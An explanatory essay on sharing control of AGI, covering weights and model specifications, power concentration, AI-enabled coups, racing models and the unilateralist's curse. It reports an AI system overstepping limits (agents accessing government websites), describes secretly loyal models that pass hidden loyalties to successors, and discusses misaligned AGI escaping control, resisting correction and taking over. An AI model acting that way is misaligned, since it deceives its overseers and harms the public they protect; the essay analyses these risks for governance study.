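# Sharing control of AGI among representatives of humanity, and who can represent humanity

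## What would it mean to decentralise the development of AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do essentially all the cognitive work that people can do. Definitions vary slightly. *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* (Lazar and Pascal, 2024) sets the threshold at the level of the median human in every cognitive function, while OpenAI writes of systems "generally smarter than humans". Some people argue that no single company, government or leader should control such a system, because the controller could impose its will on everyone else. They want many parties who represent humanity to develop it together, or at least to have a say over it. This is usually called decentralisation, but people use the word for quite different arrangements, none of which settles who could represent humanity.

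Control of AGI matters more than control of most technologies because of a possible intelligence explosion, in which AI progress becomes very fast as AI systems do the research that improves AI. If the explosion were large enough, the first project to build AGI could grow into a de facto world government, according to a note in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), a set of papers by the research organisation Forethought on governments developing AGI jointly.

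In practice, control over an AI system depends mainly on who holds its weights and who writes its specification. Model weights are the trained numbers that make up an AI model, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. A model specification, which some developers call a constitution, states how an AI system should behave and whom it should obey. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models lists three "principals" whom Claude serves: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on Claude, and the end users. Anthropic also wants Claude to put the company's supplementary guidelines ahead of more general forms of helpfulness, provided that the guidelines never conflict with the constitution. A company that holds the weights and writes the specification therefore decides whether the system runs and whose instructions it is meant to follow.

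### Who builds frontier AI, and who decides

A handful of companies, most of them American, build frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released 12 major models between 7 October and 18 November 2026, bringing their total for the year to 44, according to Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026). The lead among them changes often. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on an independent capability index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Chinese rivals, including Baidu and Alibaba, released models in the same weeks. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Alibaba's Qwen4-Max. These companies are private in the sense that no state runs them, although anyone can now buy shares in Anthropic, which went public on 19 November.

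Very few people decide what the companies build. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold, through a separate company, one special share with 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. All the ordinary shareholders together have the other 49.9%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Each founder has one vote on how to use the special share, so four people can direct it if a simple majority is enough. A trust with places for five trustees, none with a financial stake in the company, appoints four of the seven directors. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, found the prospectus unclear about who has the final say on releasing a powerful but dangerous model. At OpenAI, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone designated in his place, decides whether a model is safe enough to release, though a committee of the non-profit foundation that controls the company can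 halt the release. The US government mostly acts from outside the companies. A White House task force is setting up protocols for reporting breaches, hacks and rogue models, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*.

### Three things that "decentralise" can mean

Someone who wants to decentralise all this might want separate projects, shared control inside one project, or wide access to AI and its benefits. (An AGI project is any organisation, public, private or joint, that tries to build AGI.)

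One way to decentralise AGI development is to have several independent organisations each build AGI. By that measure, development is already fairly decentralised, and the practical question is whether to keep it so. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares several Western projects with a single merged one. It argues against merging because that would concentrate power, though Forethought calls this conclusion very uncertain. Independent rivals have the expertise and the motive to expose one another's malpractice, and they have to sell their best systems to keep up. But they also have reasons to race, which may lead them to neglect safety.

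One way to decentralise AGI development is to share control of a single project, so that several parties must agree before it acts. How much this decentralises control depends on which decisions need agreement. Forethought's own proposal, "Intelsat for AGI", is named after the international organisation that set up the first global communications satellite network. The United States would lead a joint project and run it from day to day, and other member countries would have real influence over only a small number of decisions. Forethought expects this narrow influence to make the project more feasible and less prone to bureaucracy. Shared control also needs physical safeguards. If one government keeps the only copy of the weights on its own territory, it can run the model regardless of how the others vote, so they have to rely on its promise to respect the result.

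Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, uses the word differently. He contrasts a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field) with one in which people hold power "in a decentralized way", and says OpenAI's goal is to get truly general AI into the hands of as many people as possible. This is decentralisation of access, and the supplier sets its terms. OpenAI offers its GPT-6 Cyber model only to approved security customers, and Anthropic limits Claude Mythos 5.2 to organisations that pass its verification programmes and certain enterprise customers. Customers can use the November models on TecAdmin's list only as online services, some of them through other firms' clouds, so they never get the weights, and the maker can change the price or the rules. Baidu, by contrast, published the weights of its new model, so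 anyone with suitable hardware can keep a copy. This makes access much firmer, but it gives nobody outside Baidu a say in what the company trains next. Altman does not treat access as sufficient, and adds that democratic processes, not only AI companies, should settle the key decisions about AI.

The benefits of AGI can be shared with countries that have neither access to it nor a vote on its development. Under the Intelsat plan, countries outside the project would receive a broad share of the gains but would have no say in how the project runs.

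The number of projects, control within each project, and access to AGI can vary independently. Suppose nine governments build AGI together and each may veto any major step. No government can act alone, but there is only one project, so if its security fails or its design has a flaw, no independent team exists to notice the problem or offer an alternative. Now suppose nine companies each build AGI and the chief executive of each decides everything there. There are now nine projects, but nobody inside any of them can stop the person at the top. Neither arrangement determines who can use AGI, since the governments or chief executives could keep it for their own staff or offer it free to the world.

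Plans discussed in the industry mix these arrangements. In October 2026 Altman described three possible endings of the AI race to OpenAI's staff, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. One is an international inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear energy body. According to Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar* (2026), it would audit the most powerful systems before release and control the world's consumption of computing power. The projects would stay separate, with an outside check on their largest steps. In another ending, which Altman named after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, the leading laboratories would merge into one organisation modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics. A merger would bring the number of projects down towards one but leave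 open how many parties must agree before the merged project acts. In the ending that Altman called "terrible", a single developer builds a system that can improve itself, pulls ahead of the rest of the industry and cuts its rivals off from the chips they need. Even such a firm could sell cheap access to everyone, but that access would depend on the firm's goodwill because no competitor would be left to put pressure on it.

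Altman reportedly favours the inspectorate, and OpenAI plans to choose within a year which path to back. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are also preparing a self-regulatory body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, for launch in late 2026 or early 2027. Meta and Nvidia oppose it, arguing that it would protect the three largest laboratories from smaller competitors. Whatever their motive, their complaint illustrates how companies could share control with one another without sharing it with anyone else.

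### The prior question: whether to build AGI at all

All of these arrangements assume that somebody will build AGI. Lazar and Pascal object that no democratic public has agreed to that. They argue that in a democracy the people are sovereign and should govern together as equals, at least through their representatives. AGI could reshape economies, politics and communities more than any earlier invention, yet a few people at even fewer companies are now choosing whether to build it. So Lazar and Pascal call for a "greenlight", a public decision on whether to build AGI at all, in addition to guardrails that limit the harm from projects already under way.

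Lazar and Pascal cite human cloning as proof that societies can slow or stop a technology. It does prove that restraint is possible, but it is a less useful guide to how hard restraint would be with AGI. Nobody had invested tens of billions of dollars in cloning people, and Lazar and Pascal themselves argue that investments of that size end up setting a company's agenda whatever its legal structure.

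That last claim is also why Lazar and Pascal doubt that companies can meet the demand by consulting the public. Some laboratories had already gathered what they called democratic inputs, and Lazar and Pascal welcome the results. But a company that accepts inputs still controls the agenda and decides where inputs are welcome. When the public interest and the return on investment conflict, such as over which data to train on, they expect the company to choose the return. They cite OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 as an example. The board dismissed Altman, but he returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

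The episode supports part of the claim, since a board with the legal power to act could not make its decision last. But the independent review that Stokel-Walker mentions attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety, so it is not clear that the dispute was between the public and the investors. OpenAI has since restructured, and the foundation's safety committee now has a written right to stop a release. It is hard to tell from outside whether the committee would use that right against the company's commercial interest. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, though the committee's chair does not.

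If a public voted for AGI, Lazar and Pascal would want a publicly funded developer, driven purely by the public interest, to work alongside the private ones. They think the closest existing American scheme, the National AI Research Resource, would need roughly ten times the commitment. They would still worry about success, because an AGI better than most people at every cognitive task would probably also be better at governing. Clubs, agencies and eventually whole states would be strongly tempted to let it make decisions, until it chose society's priorities as well as the means to reach them. This could happen even with a perfectly obedient system, because people who rely on automation tend to stop using the controls they have, so a vote to build AGI would partly determine whether later votes matter.

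Companies have begun to address, on their own terms, the question of whether to build AGI. Around the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI published an essay signed by Altman, its president Greg Brockman and the company, which Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* summarises. OpenAI proposes limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people, which could shift as confidence in safety techniques grows, and proof of adequate safeguards before developers pass each new threshold of capability. It writes that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control, but it also treats it as imperative to keep building smarter AI, and it suggests how to measure the thresholds itself. The proposal goes further than most corporate statements, but it is still a company's answer to a question that Lazar and Pascal want the public to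 answer.

### Whose decision would count

Lazar and Pascal want "democratic publics" to greenlight AGI, but it is unclear who should vote. If Americans voted against AGI, American laboratories would have to stop, but Alibaba and Baidu would not. If Americans voted in favour, people in Nigeria and Indonesia would live with the result without having voted. Many people also live under governments that they cannot vote out. No procedure exists by which all of humanity decides anything, so somebody has to decide in its place.

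That somebody is a proxy: a person, body or procedure that decides in place of the people whose preferences are supposed to count. The case for decentralising AGI therefore poses a problem in two parts. One part asks whether many parties should hold control, and in which of the senses above. The other asks which parties those should be, and why anyone should expect their decisions to match what people want. The main candidates are these:

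- Governments can make and enforce law, and some of them answer to voters, but each speaks at most for its own country.
- Groups of states would bring in people who live outside the country that hosts the project, with each member representing its people only as well as its government does.
- Companies already have the weights and the expertise, and Anthropic's filing, which KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* quotes, describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", although no public elected them.
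- Shareholders can number in the millions and do vote, in proportion to the shares they own.
- Citizens chosen by lot, who hear evidence and deliberate in a citizens' assembly, can resemble the wider public more closely than a parliament does, though nobody has voted for them.
- An AI system might one day work out what billions of people want, under a specification that some smaller group would have to write.

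Solving one part of the problem does not solve the other. Nine vetoes may be worth having even if all nine holders represent people badly, because each holder can stop the other eight from imposing something on the rest of the world. For that purpose, the holders should differ from one another and resist bribery and threats, and it matters less whether they follow anybody's wishes. But if an AGI project is meant to actively carry out what humanity wants, vetoes are not enough, and how well the holders represent people is decisive.

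## What is the danger if one body controls AGI?

In September 2026 Altman warned that one person or company might use an extraordinarily powerful AI to impose their worldview on everyone, and that "the results could be extremely dystopian", according to The Western Journal's *Sam Altman Warns a Super-AI Is on the Way*. Such warnings rarely explain how an organisation would gain so much power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) tries to, in a short note that its author describes as closer to work in progress than a finished paper.

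### How the first project could become a world government

Forethought's argument has four premises:

1. Alignment is achievable, which means that developers can make an AGI reliably pursue the goals they choose for it.
2. The project's governing board controls the model specification. Somebody has to write that document, and the obvious arrangement gives the board the last word wherever the text is unclear or needs changing. The board then controls the AGI and also the later systems that the AGI builds.
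3. AI progress is so fast that AGI soon leads to superintelligence. The project thereby gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals.
4. Nobody outside the project stops it in time.

If all four hold, the board decides what happens next for the whole world. Forethought imagines that the project could quickly automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army, disarm other military powers without bloodshed and keep anyone else from building superintelligence, whether by persuasion, sabotage or force. It admits that this is speculative. The board might also give power back, perhaps by publishing the model weights or handing them to political leaders, but people outside the project would have no way to make it do so.

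### Where the argument could fail

Developers do not yet have the control over AI that the alignment premise requires. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that its agents had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission (Görgen, 2026, *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*). If alignment fails, no board becomes a world government, but people outside the project are no better off, because they may face a superintelligence that nobody controls.

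By default, the board has the final say over the AGI's specification, but a project could change this. The specification could require the AGI to refuse to help anyone seize power, including the board, and the project could require outside consent for amendments. Both safeguards would need protection from whoever holds the weights, since they can retrain the model.

The premise about speed is the most contested. Forethought says the outcome depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts, and how far the project can manage without outsiders such as chip suppliers. It claims only that nobody can rule out an intelligence explosion that is fast, sustained and concentrated. Some in the industry go further. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving" and that forthcoming models could automate AI research, according to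 Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Wang sells AI, but he made this prediction while urging the industry to leave its default path. No company is far ahead today, and a lead of a few months would be decisive only if those months brought more progress than rivals could make up.

Whether anyone could stop an AGI project depends on who runs it. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government starts with far more armed force, can watch what the company does and can take it over. A government's project has no such authority above it, but other countries could threaten war, or withhold the components that chip factories need, until they received a copy of the model's weights. These threats would be weaker against a coalition of governments, which could include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer hostile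 states outside. Sharing control among governments therefore makes the group harder for outsiders to resist, but Forethought still favours a coalition because it thinks the other members can oppose one that turns authoritarian.

A body with a decisive advantage over others could dominate them, but it might choose not to. The economist Kaushik Basu, in *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?*, points out that the only time a country used atomic bombs in war was when the United States had a monopoly on them, and he thinks the same logic may apply to AI. But the United States kept its monopoly until 1949 and did not use the bomb again after Hiroshima and Nagasaki or try to rule the world. Its arsenal was small at first, though, and stopping Soviet scientists from building their own bomb would have required a major war. A superintelligence that could quietly sabotage every rival would make domination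 much easier.

### How a few people could seize power

A world government is the extreme case, but a small group could also use AI to take over a single country, possibly with a much smaller lead over its rivals. Until now, rulers have needed many people to cooperate. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) lists censors, police officers, intelligence analysts and bureaucrats, any of whom may steal, leak or conspire. The most capable are the most dangerous to the ruler, since a general who wins wars is also well placed to mount a coup. Dictators have therefore tended to choose loyal people over talented ones, and their states have been governed badly as a result.

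Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that AI could help dictators watch their subordinates more closely or replace them altogether. For example, it could flag a change in a local official's spending or meetings without relying on informants.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) applies this reasoning to small groups in general, including leaders of democracies and AI companies. The main danger it describes is that AI systems loyal to one person could replace the people whose cooperation a coup requires. A soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a civil servant can resign or call a journalist. If AI systems do those jobs and obey whoever is at the top, nobody is left to refuse. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns Superintelligent AI Could Fuel a 'Totalitarian Nightmare'*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has similarly said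 that repression by AI needs far fewer people than older forms of state control, and that democratic governments could also use it on their own populations. Anthropic sells AI to governments, so Amodei has an interest in how they see these risks, but the point does not depend on trusting him.

An AI system can also have a secret loyalty, meaning it appears to serve its official users while covertly working for somebody else. Suppose a senior person at an AI company has a model trained to follow his orders in certain circumstances. The army then buys the model and tests it, and it behaves perfectly because the loyalty has no effect until he uses it. If AI systems design their successors, they might pass the loyalty on to later models without the human developers knowing. Forethought thinks a single project would make a secret loyalty easier to install unnoticed, because fewer outside experts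 could expose it.

Finally, a few people might keep the best systems to themselves. Amodei describes a future AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacentre", equivalent to tens of millions of highly skilled people. A faction with sole access to such a system could plan, hack and produce propaganda with help that no court, newspaper or rival party could match. A single project would have no competitors pushing it to sell its best models. Rules could require it to give others access, but Forethought notes that such rules would be easier to reverse than the pressure of competition. Even now, when a developer limits a dangerous model to approved customers, it keeps the model from criminals but also widens the gap between insiders and everyone else.

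nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a post for Forethought's newsletter under a pseudonym, estimates how likely all this is. If superintelligence arrives this century and developers solve the alignment problem, the author puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%. Most of that risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes in which a company leader acts alone add up to only about 8%. The figures come from gut estimates and a simple model that takes further gut estimates as its input, so they record one person's judgement. The ranking is more useful, because it rests on a reason that others can check: a company has to get past its own government, and a head of government does not.

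That reason is weaker if the government does not want to act. Görgen describes the accord that Donald Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026. It leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions. A government could still pass laws or seize a company under the accord, but this power does not restrain the company if the leader who should use it is the company's partner.

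### Why a permanent error is worse than a temporary one

Most bad governments end when the ruler dies, loses an election or a war, or loses the army's support, and the next government can undo some of the damage. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* argues that power gained through AI would probably reinforce itself, because the holders would use their advantage to secure their position. Surveillance could expose opponents before they organise, military superiority could deter other states from intervening, and an obedient AI army would not change sides.

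The harm a tyranny does depends heavily on how long it lasts. If it has a 10% chance of ending in any given year, it lasts ten years on average. If AI cuts that chance to 0.1%, the average rises to a thousand years, and the tyranny does a hundred times as much harm even if no single year is any worse. If the chance falls to zero, the harm continues for as long as humanity exists.

The risk of a permanent error also adds up over time. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that whoever controls AGI takes over for good. The chance that this has happened is about 40% after 50 years and 63% after a century. The first controllers may be trustworthy, but they will have successors, and one bad successor is enough. By contrast, a country that has a bad government one year in a hundred and then recovers is well governed by historical standards.

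A body that controlled AGI could make a permanent mistake even if its members meant well. Many governments that were considered respectable in 1800 permitted slavery. If a board of their most admired statesmen had been able to make its values permanent, it might have done so with a clear conscience. People who can still change course can discover and correct such mistakes. A small chance of a permanent error may therefore deserve more attention than a large chance of a temporary one, even if both would do similar harm in the first decade.

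### Obedient AGI and the motives of its controllers

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that making AGI do exactly what people tell it could reduce one catastrophic risk while raising another. They define AGI as AI that is superior to humans in virtually every cognitive capacity, which is a higher bar than the one used here.

An AGI with goals that its designers did not intend may try to disempower humanity, because power and resources help with almost any goal. An AGI aligned with its controllers will do what they want, even when they want something terrible. A would-be dictator cannot rely on a disobedient AGI to carry out a plan with many steps, so a more obedient one is more useful to him and makes everyone else's safety depend more on his motives.

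Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call this a tradeoff rather than an inescapable dilemma, and say its severity depends on circumstances, above all on whom the AGI serves. Aligning an AGI with one group's goals does not protect people outside that group. If the AGI serves only a chief executive, nearly everyone is unprotected. If it serves every being whose interests count morally, alignment by itself no longer threatens anyone.

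The obstacle to this inclusive solution is that someone can change the AGI later. A small amount of further training can override the behaviour developers have instilled in today's language models. Developers can also alter some behaviour by adjusting a model's internal representations. Anyone who controls the weights could therefore take an AGI that serves everybody and retrain it to serve him. Corrigibility, a safety property that lets people correct a system after they have built it, has the same weakness, because a usurper could use it to redirect the system just as honest developers use it to fix a mistake.

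Developers could instead train an AGI to resist misuse, even by its own designers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect that a highly capable agent with that goal would usually succeed. But then its goals have to be correct from the start, because it may also resist people trying to fix a real error. Customers and companies also have commercial reasons to prefer an assistant that does as they ask.

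The danger also depends on whether an AGI keeps the goals its controllers had when they trained it or updates as their goals change. An AGI that keeps the old goals is less useful to an ambitious ruler whose plans evolve, but it can become misaligned as the world changes. One that updates avoids this misalignment, but for the same reason it can serve a ruler through every stage of a takeover.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that some influential alignment techniques, to the extent that they work, plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. They extrapolate from language models to systems that nobody has built, and they call the conclusion speculative. It also doesn't imply that developers should leave AGI unaligned. Partial alignment could be worse than either full alignment or none, if it makes an AGI obedient enough to misuse without making it safe.

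Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest several measures that reduce the risks of both misuse and misalignment: independent risk assessments before release, clear liability for harm, and less intense competition between developers, which would also help prevent accidents. They argue that institutions have more influence over misuse than over a sudden takeover by a misaligned AI. Once a powerful enough system is trying to disempower humanity, social arrangements can do little to stop it, whereas misuse depends on who has access, what they want and who is watching them. Requiring several parties to agree changes who can give the AGI orders but not how obedient it is.

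### How much does collective agreement help?

Suppose a single leader who controls AGI would have a 10% chance of abusing it. This figure is invented for illustration.

Now suppose that nine members share control and five must agree before the AGI acts. Each member would agree to an abuse with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. The risk is the chance that at least five of them agree:

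P = Σ C(9, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(9−k), for k from 5 to 9,

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of nine. The sum is about 0.09%, or one chance in 1,100. Requiring agreement has cut the risk by a factor of more than 100, although no individual member is any more virtuous than the single leader was.

Nearly all of this gain depends on the members having independent motives, and in politics they often do not. Five of the nine governments might belong to one political movement and follow its leader. One briber might be rich enough to buy the whole board. A crisis, such as a claim that an enemy is about to attack, might persuade members who would normally refuse. The members might all take advice from the same AGI, so that a secret loyalty in that system would affect every vote.

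The table shows the risk under several such assumptions. Each member taken alone still has a 10% chance of agreeing to an abuse, except in the row where one leader directs five votes.

| Who decides | What links the members | Risk of abuse |
|---|---|---|
| One leader | Not applicable | 10% |
| Five of nine | Nothing | 0.09% |
| Five of nine | All act as one person in 10% of cases | 1.1% |
| Five of nine | All act as one person in 50% of cases | 5.0% |
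| Five of nine | A crisis, with a probability of 10%, raises each member's chance of agreeing to 55%; otherwise it is 5% | 6.2% |
| Five of nine | One leader, with a 10% chance of abuse, directs five votes | 10% |

If members share a motive in only one case out of ten, the risk is twelve times as high as with independent members. The crisis raises the risk even more, although members still decide independently during it, because once each is slightly more likely than not to agree, a majority usually agrees. The risk is still lower than with a single leader in every row but the last. But a board's designer would do better to choose members whom no single party, payment or emergency could sway together than to add more members who resemble one another.

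The calculation also assumes that no member can run the weights without the others. A voting rule that blocks abuse can also block useful action, so the choice of rule matters.

### What if progress is slow?

Sceptics doubt that a single project will ever get far enough ahead for any of this to matter. Forethought includes their scenario among the possible outcomes, one in which bottlenecks hold AI back, competitors soon catch up, real-world effects arrive slowly, and governments cope. Rival companies, armed states and, where they exist, courts and voters would then still limit whoever built AGI first.

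AI might even strengthen some of these checks. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, suggests that if AI spreads knowledge cheaply and fairly equally, citizens could use it to compare politicians' claims with the evidence and with their earlier statements, which now takes time and expertise that most voters lack. This would depend on citizens having AI that the politicians do not control. Page also describes a bad scenario that resembles Orwell's *1984*.

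Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give a reason to doubt that slow progress is enough. They argue that economies and states have served human interests largely because they needed people to take part. As AI takes over more of the work and the decisions, economies and states need people less. Elections may continue but give people less influence. People also cannot easily use one institution to protect another, since companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of those profits on shaping laws and public opinion.

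This argument is conceptual, and it does not predict that one body will end up in charge, since almost everyone, including rulers, might lose influence. Gradual change also leaves time to notice the problem and pass laws against it, although Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would coordinate. If they are right, a slow transition would greatly reduce the danger that the first AGI project takes over the world, but the checks that sceptics rely on could still weaken over the following decades.

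## When do more independent AGI projects make things worse?

Rival projects can keep one another from taking over the world, but each of them can also cause a disaster on its own. Suppose that every AGI project has a 5% chance of building a misaligned system that escapes control and does irreversible harm. The figure is purely illustrative. If the projects' chances are independent, the risk that at least one of them ends in disaster is

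P = 1 − 0.95^n,

where n is the number of projects. One project gives 5%, five give about 23% and ten give about 40%.

The risks from different projects are probably not independent. Developers hire from the same pool of researchers and read the same papers, so if one team misses a flaw, the others may well miss it too. Regulation and racing could also change how dangerous each project is.

| Assumption | One project | Five projects | Ten projects |
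|---|---|---|---|
| Each project has an independent 5% risk | 5% | 23% | 40% |
| A flaw common to all projects causes about four-fifths of the risk | 5% | 9% | 14% |
| A flaw common to all projects causes all of the risk | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Regulation cuts each project's independent risk to 1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Racing doubles each project's independent risk to 10% | 5% (no rival) | 41% | 65% |

Five regulated projects are about as safe as one unregulated project, so the quality of the rules can matter as much as the number of projects. If all projects use the same safety method, each new one adds less risk, but a failure of that method would affect all of them.

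### Does one bad system outweigh several good ones?

The calculation assumes that one failure is enough for catastrophe. A commenter defends this assumption in a reply to Davidson and Hadshar's comparison, for Forethought, of one Western project with several. The commenter imagines each project drawing from an urn of aligned and misaligned AIs, so more projects mean a higher chance that somebody draws a misaligned one. The commenter thinks that attack is easier than defence, because humans die easily, give in to threats and have no quick defence against an engineered pandemic. A three-month head start for one developer's aligned AGI may not help much against another developer's misaligned one. The commenter would rather have one careful project that inspects each system, uses the aligned ones to improve safety research, and only then draws again.

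One of the two researchers replied that a single responsible laboratory might make the other projects safer. It could find a way to align AGI and share the method, or produce convincing evidence that standard training makes AI systems seek power. It could also show that safe development is commercially viable, leaving its rivals no excuse for neglecting safety. The commenter doubted that companies would hand valuable secrets to competitors.

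Suppose five projects each have an independent 5% risk of producing a misaligned AGI. If one aligned AGI were always enough to protect the world, disaster would happen only if all five were misaligned, a chance of about one in three million. If one misaligned AGI is enough to destroy the world, the chance is 23%. Between these extremes, aligned systems would have to stop about 80% of the misaligned ones for five projects to be as safe as one, and about 90% for ten. The researcher expects aligned systems to prevail for the next few years but thinks misaligned ones could gain the advantage once AI can design weapons of mass destruction.

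Theft of model weights works in a similar way, because a thief needs to succeed only once. The commenter supposes an attacker has a 50% chance of stealing the weights of a single project. Against three projects, the attacker has to split its effort, so its chance against each falls to 33%, but its chance of stealing at least one set rises to 70%.

### Why rivals skip safety

Racing can add projects and make each one more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

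A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, not even their own, and one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more likely to fail by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

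s = µ/(en),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. The temptation to cut corners does not depend on the number of teams, but the cost does, because a team with many rivals will probably lose anyway and has less of its own success to put at risk. Doubling the number of teams therefore halves the level of safety, unless the teams were being fully safe with room to spare.

The model's formulas give these risks of disaster when µ = 2:

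| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Having more teams in a race to build AGI nearly always increases the risk, as does more hostility between them. More teams can reduce the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak, reckless team is then less likely to win. The risk also rises when teams know more about their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak will take risks with safety. If everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses its level of safety according to its lead over the second team, so a close race is dangerous.

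The model leaves out the accidents counted in the earlier calculation. In the model, a team that takes every precaution never fails, and the losers' AIs do no harm. Its figures therefore measure only the danger that racing adds, and real projects could face both that danger and the accidents.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports on a race with human participants, and the effect in its title fits the prediction that weaker teams take more risks. But an idealised game is weak evidence of how large the effect is in companies with lawyers, regulators and reputations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may be at a disadvantage against firms that put speed first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes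 public debate harder. It cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how the number of competing laboratories might affect risk while AI comes to automate research. Each laboratory benefits from arriving early but bears only part of the danger its speed creates. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe with three racing laboratories, a figure taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model then gives 53% with two laboratories and 81% with four or five. Because Gan also assumes that the industry is equally dangerous at a given pace however many laboratories it has, these differences come entirely from how hard the laboratories race. The direction of the change is more informative than the percentages,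 which depend on the assumed 75%.

### The unilateralist's curse

Separate projects can be dangerous even if nobody wants to win. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers people who all want what is best for everyone but disagree about what that is. If any of them can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for everyone. For example, twenty countries might each be able to cool the planet by spraying aerosols into the atmosphere. If nineteen decide that this is too risky and one disagrees, that country will spray anyway and cool the planet for all of them.

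In their model, each person estimates the value of an action, with a random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. Suppose the action is harmful, with a true value of −1, and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has a 16% chance of mistakenly thinking the action is good. The chance that at least one person makes this mistake is about 50% with four people and 58% with five. If the five hold a majority vote and respect the result, the chance that they go ahead falls to about 3%.

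An AGI developer faces this kind of decision when it judges whether a system is safe enough to train or release. Five careful developers might each be right most of the time, but the one that most underestimates the danger would still go first. National laws may not solve the problem, because the least cautious country would decide for the rest. A developer could correct for this on its own by demanding stronger evidence of safety when many others could also act. But it might lose money by waiting, and the model leaves out commercial motives.

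The curse can also prevent good actions when any one person can block them. If an action has a true value of +1 and five people can each block it, there is a 58% chance that at least one will. Bostrom and colleagues cite the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes reflect national interests, but others may reflect honest mistakes about what would be good for the world.

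*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply on a discussion forum, argues that lone actors have often done a lot of good. Its examples include Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery, and Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who decided that a warning of an American missile attack was false. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether following their principle would have made history better.

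These examples only weakly support having separate AGI projects. A mistake by Tubman would not have ended civilisation. Petrov did good by refusing, and a shared project can also give its members and staff the right to refuse. One commenter on the reply recommends that people form their own opinions but make dangerous decisions together.

### Can rivals agree to slow down?

In September 2026 Amodei called for developers to "pace the frontier" by slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, among others, soon supported him, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect established firms. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and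 Koh (2026) describe these events and ask when profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to.

In their model, two firms adjust their speed at every moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If either firm's AI gets ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The result depends on how large that risk is:

- If the risk is low, both firms race.
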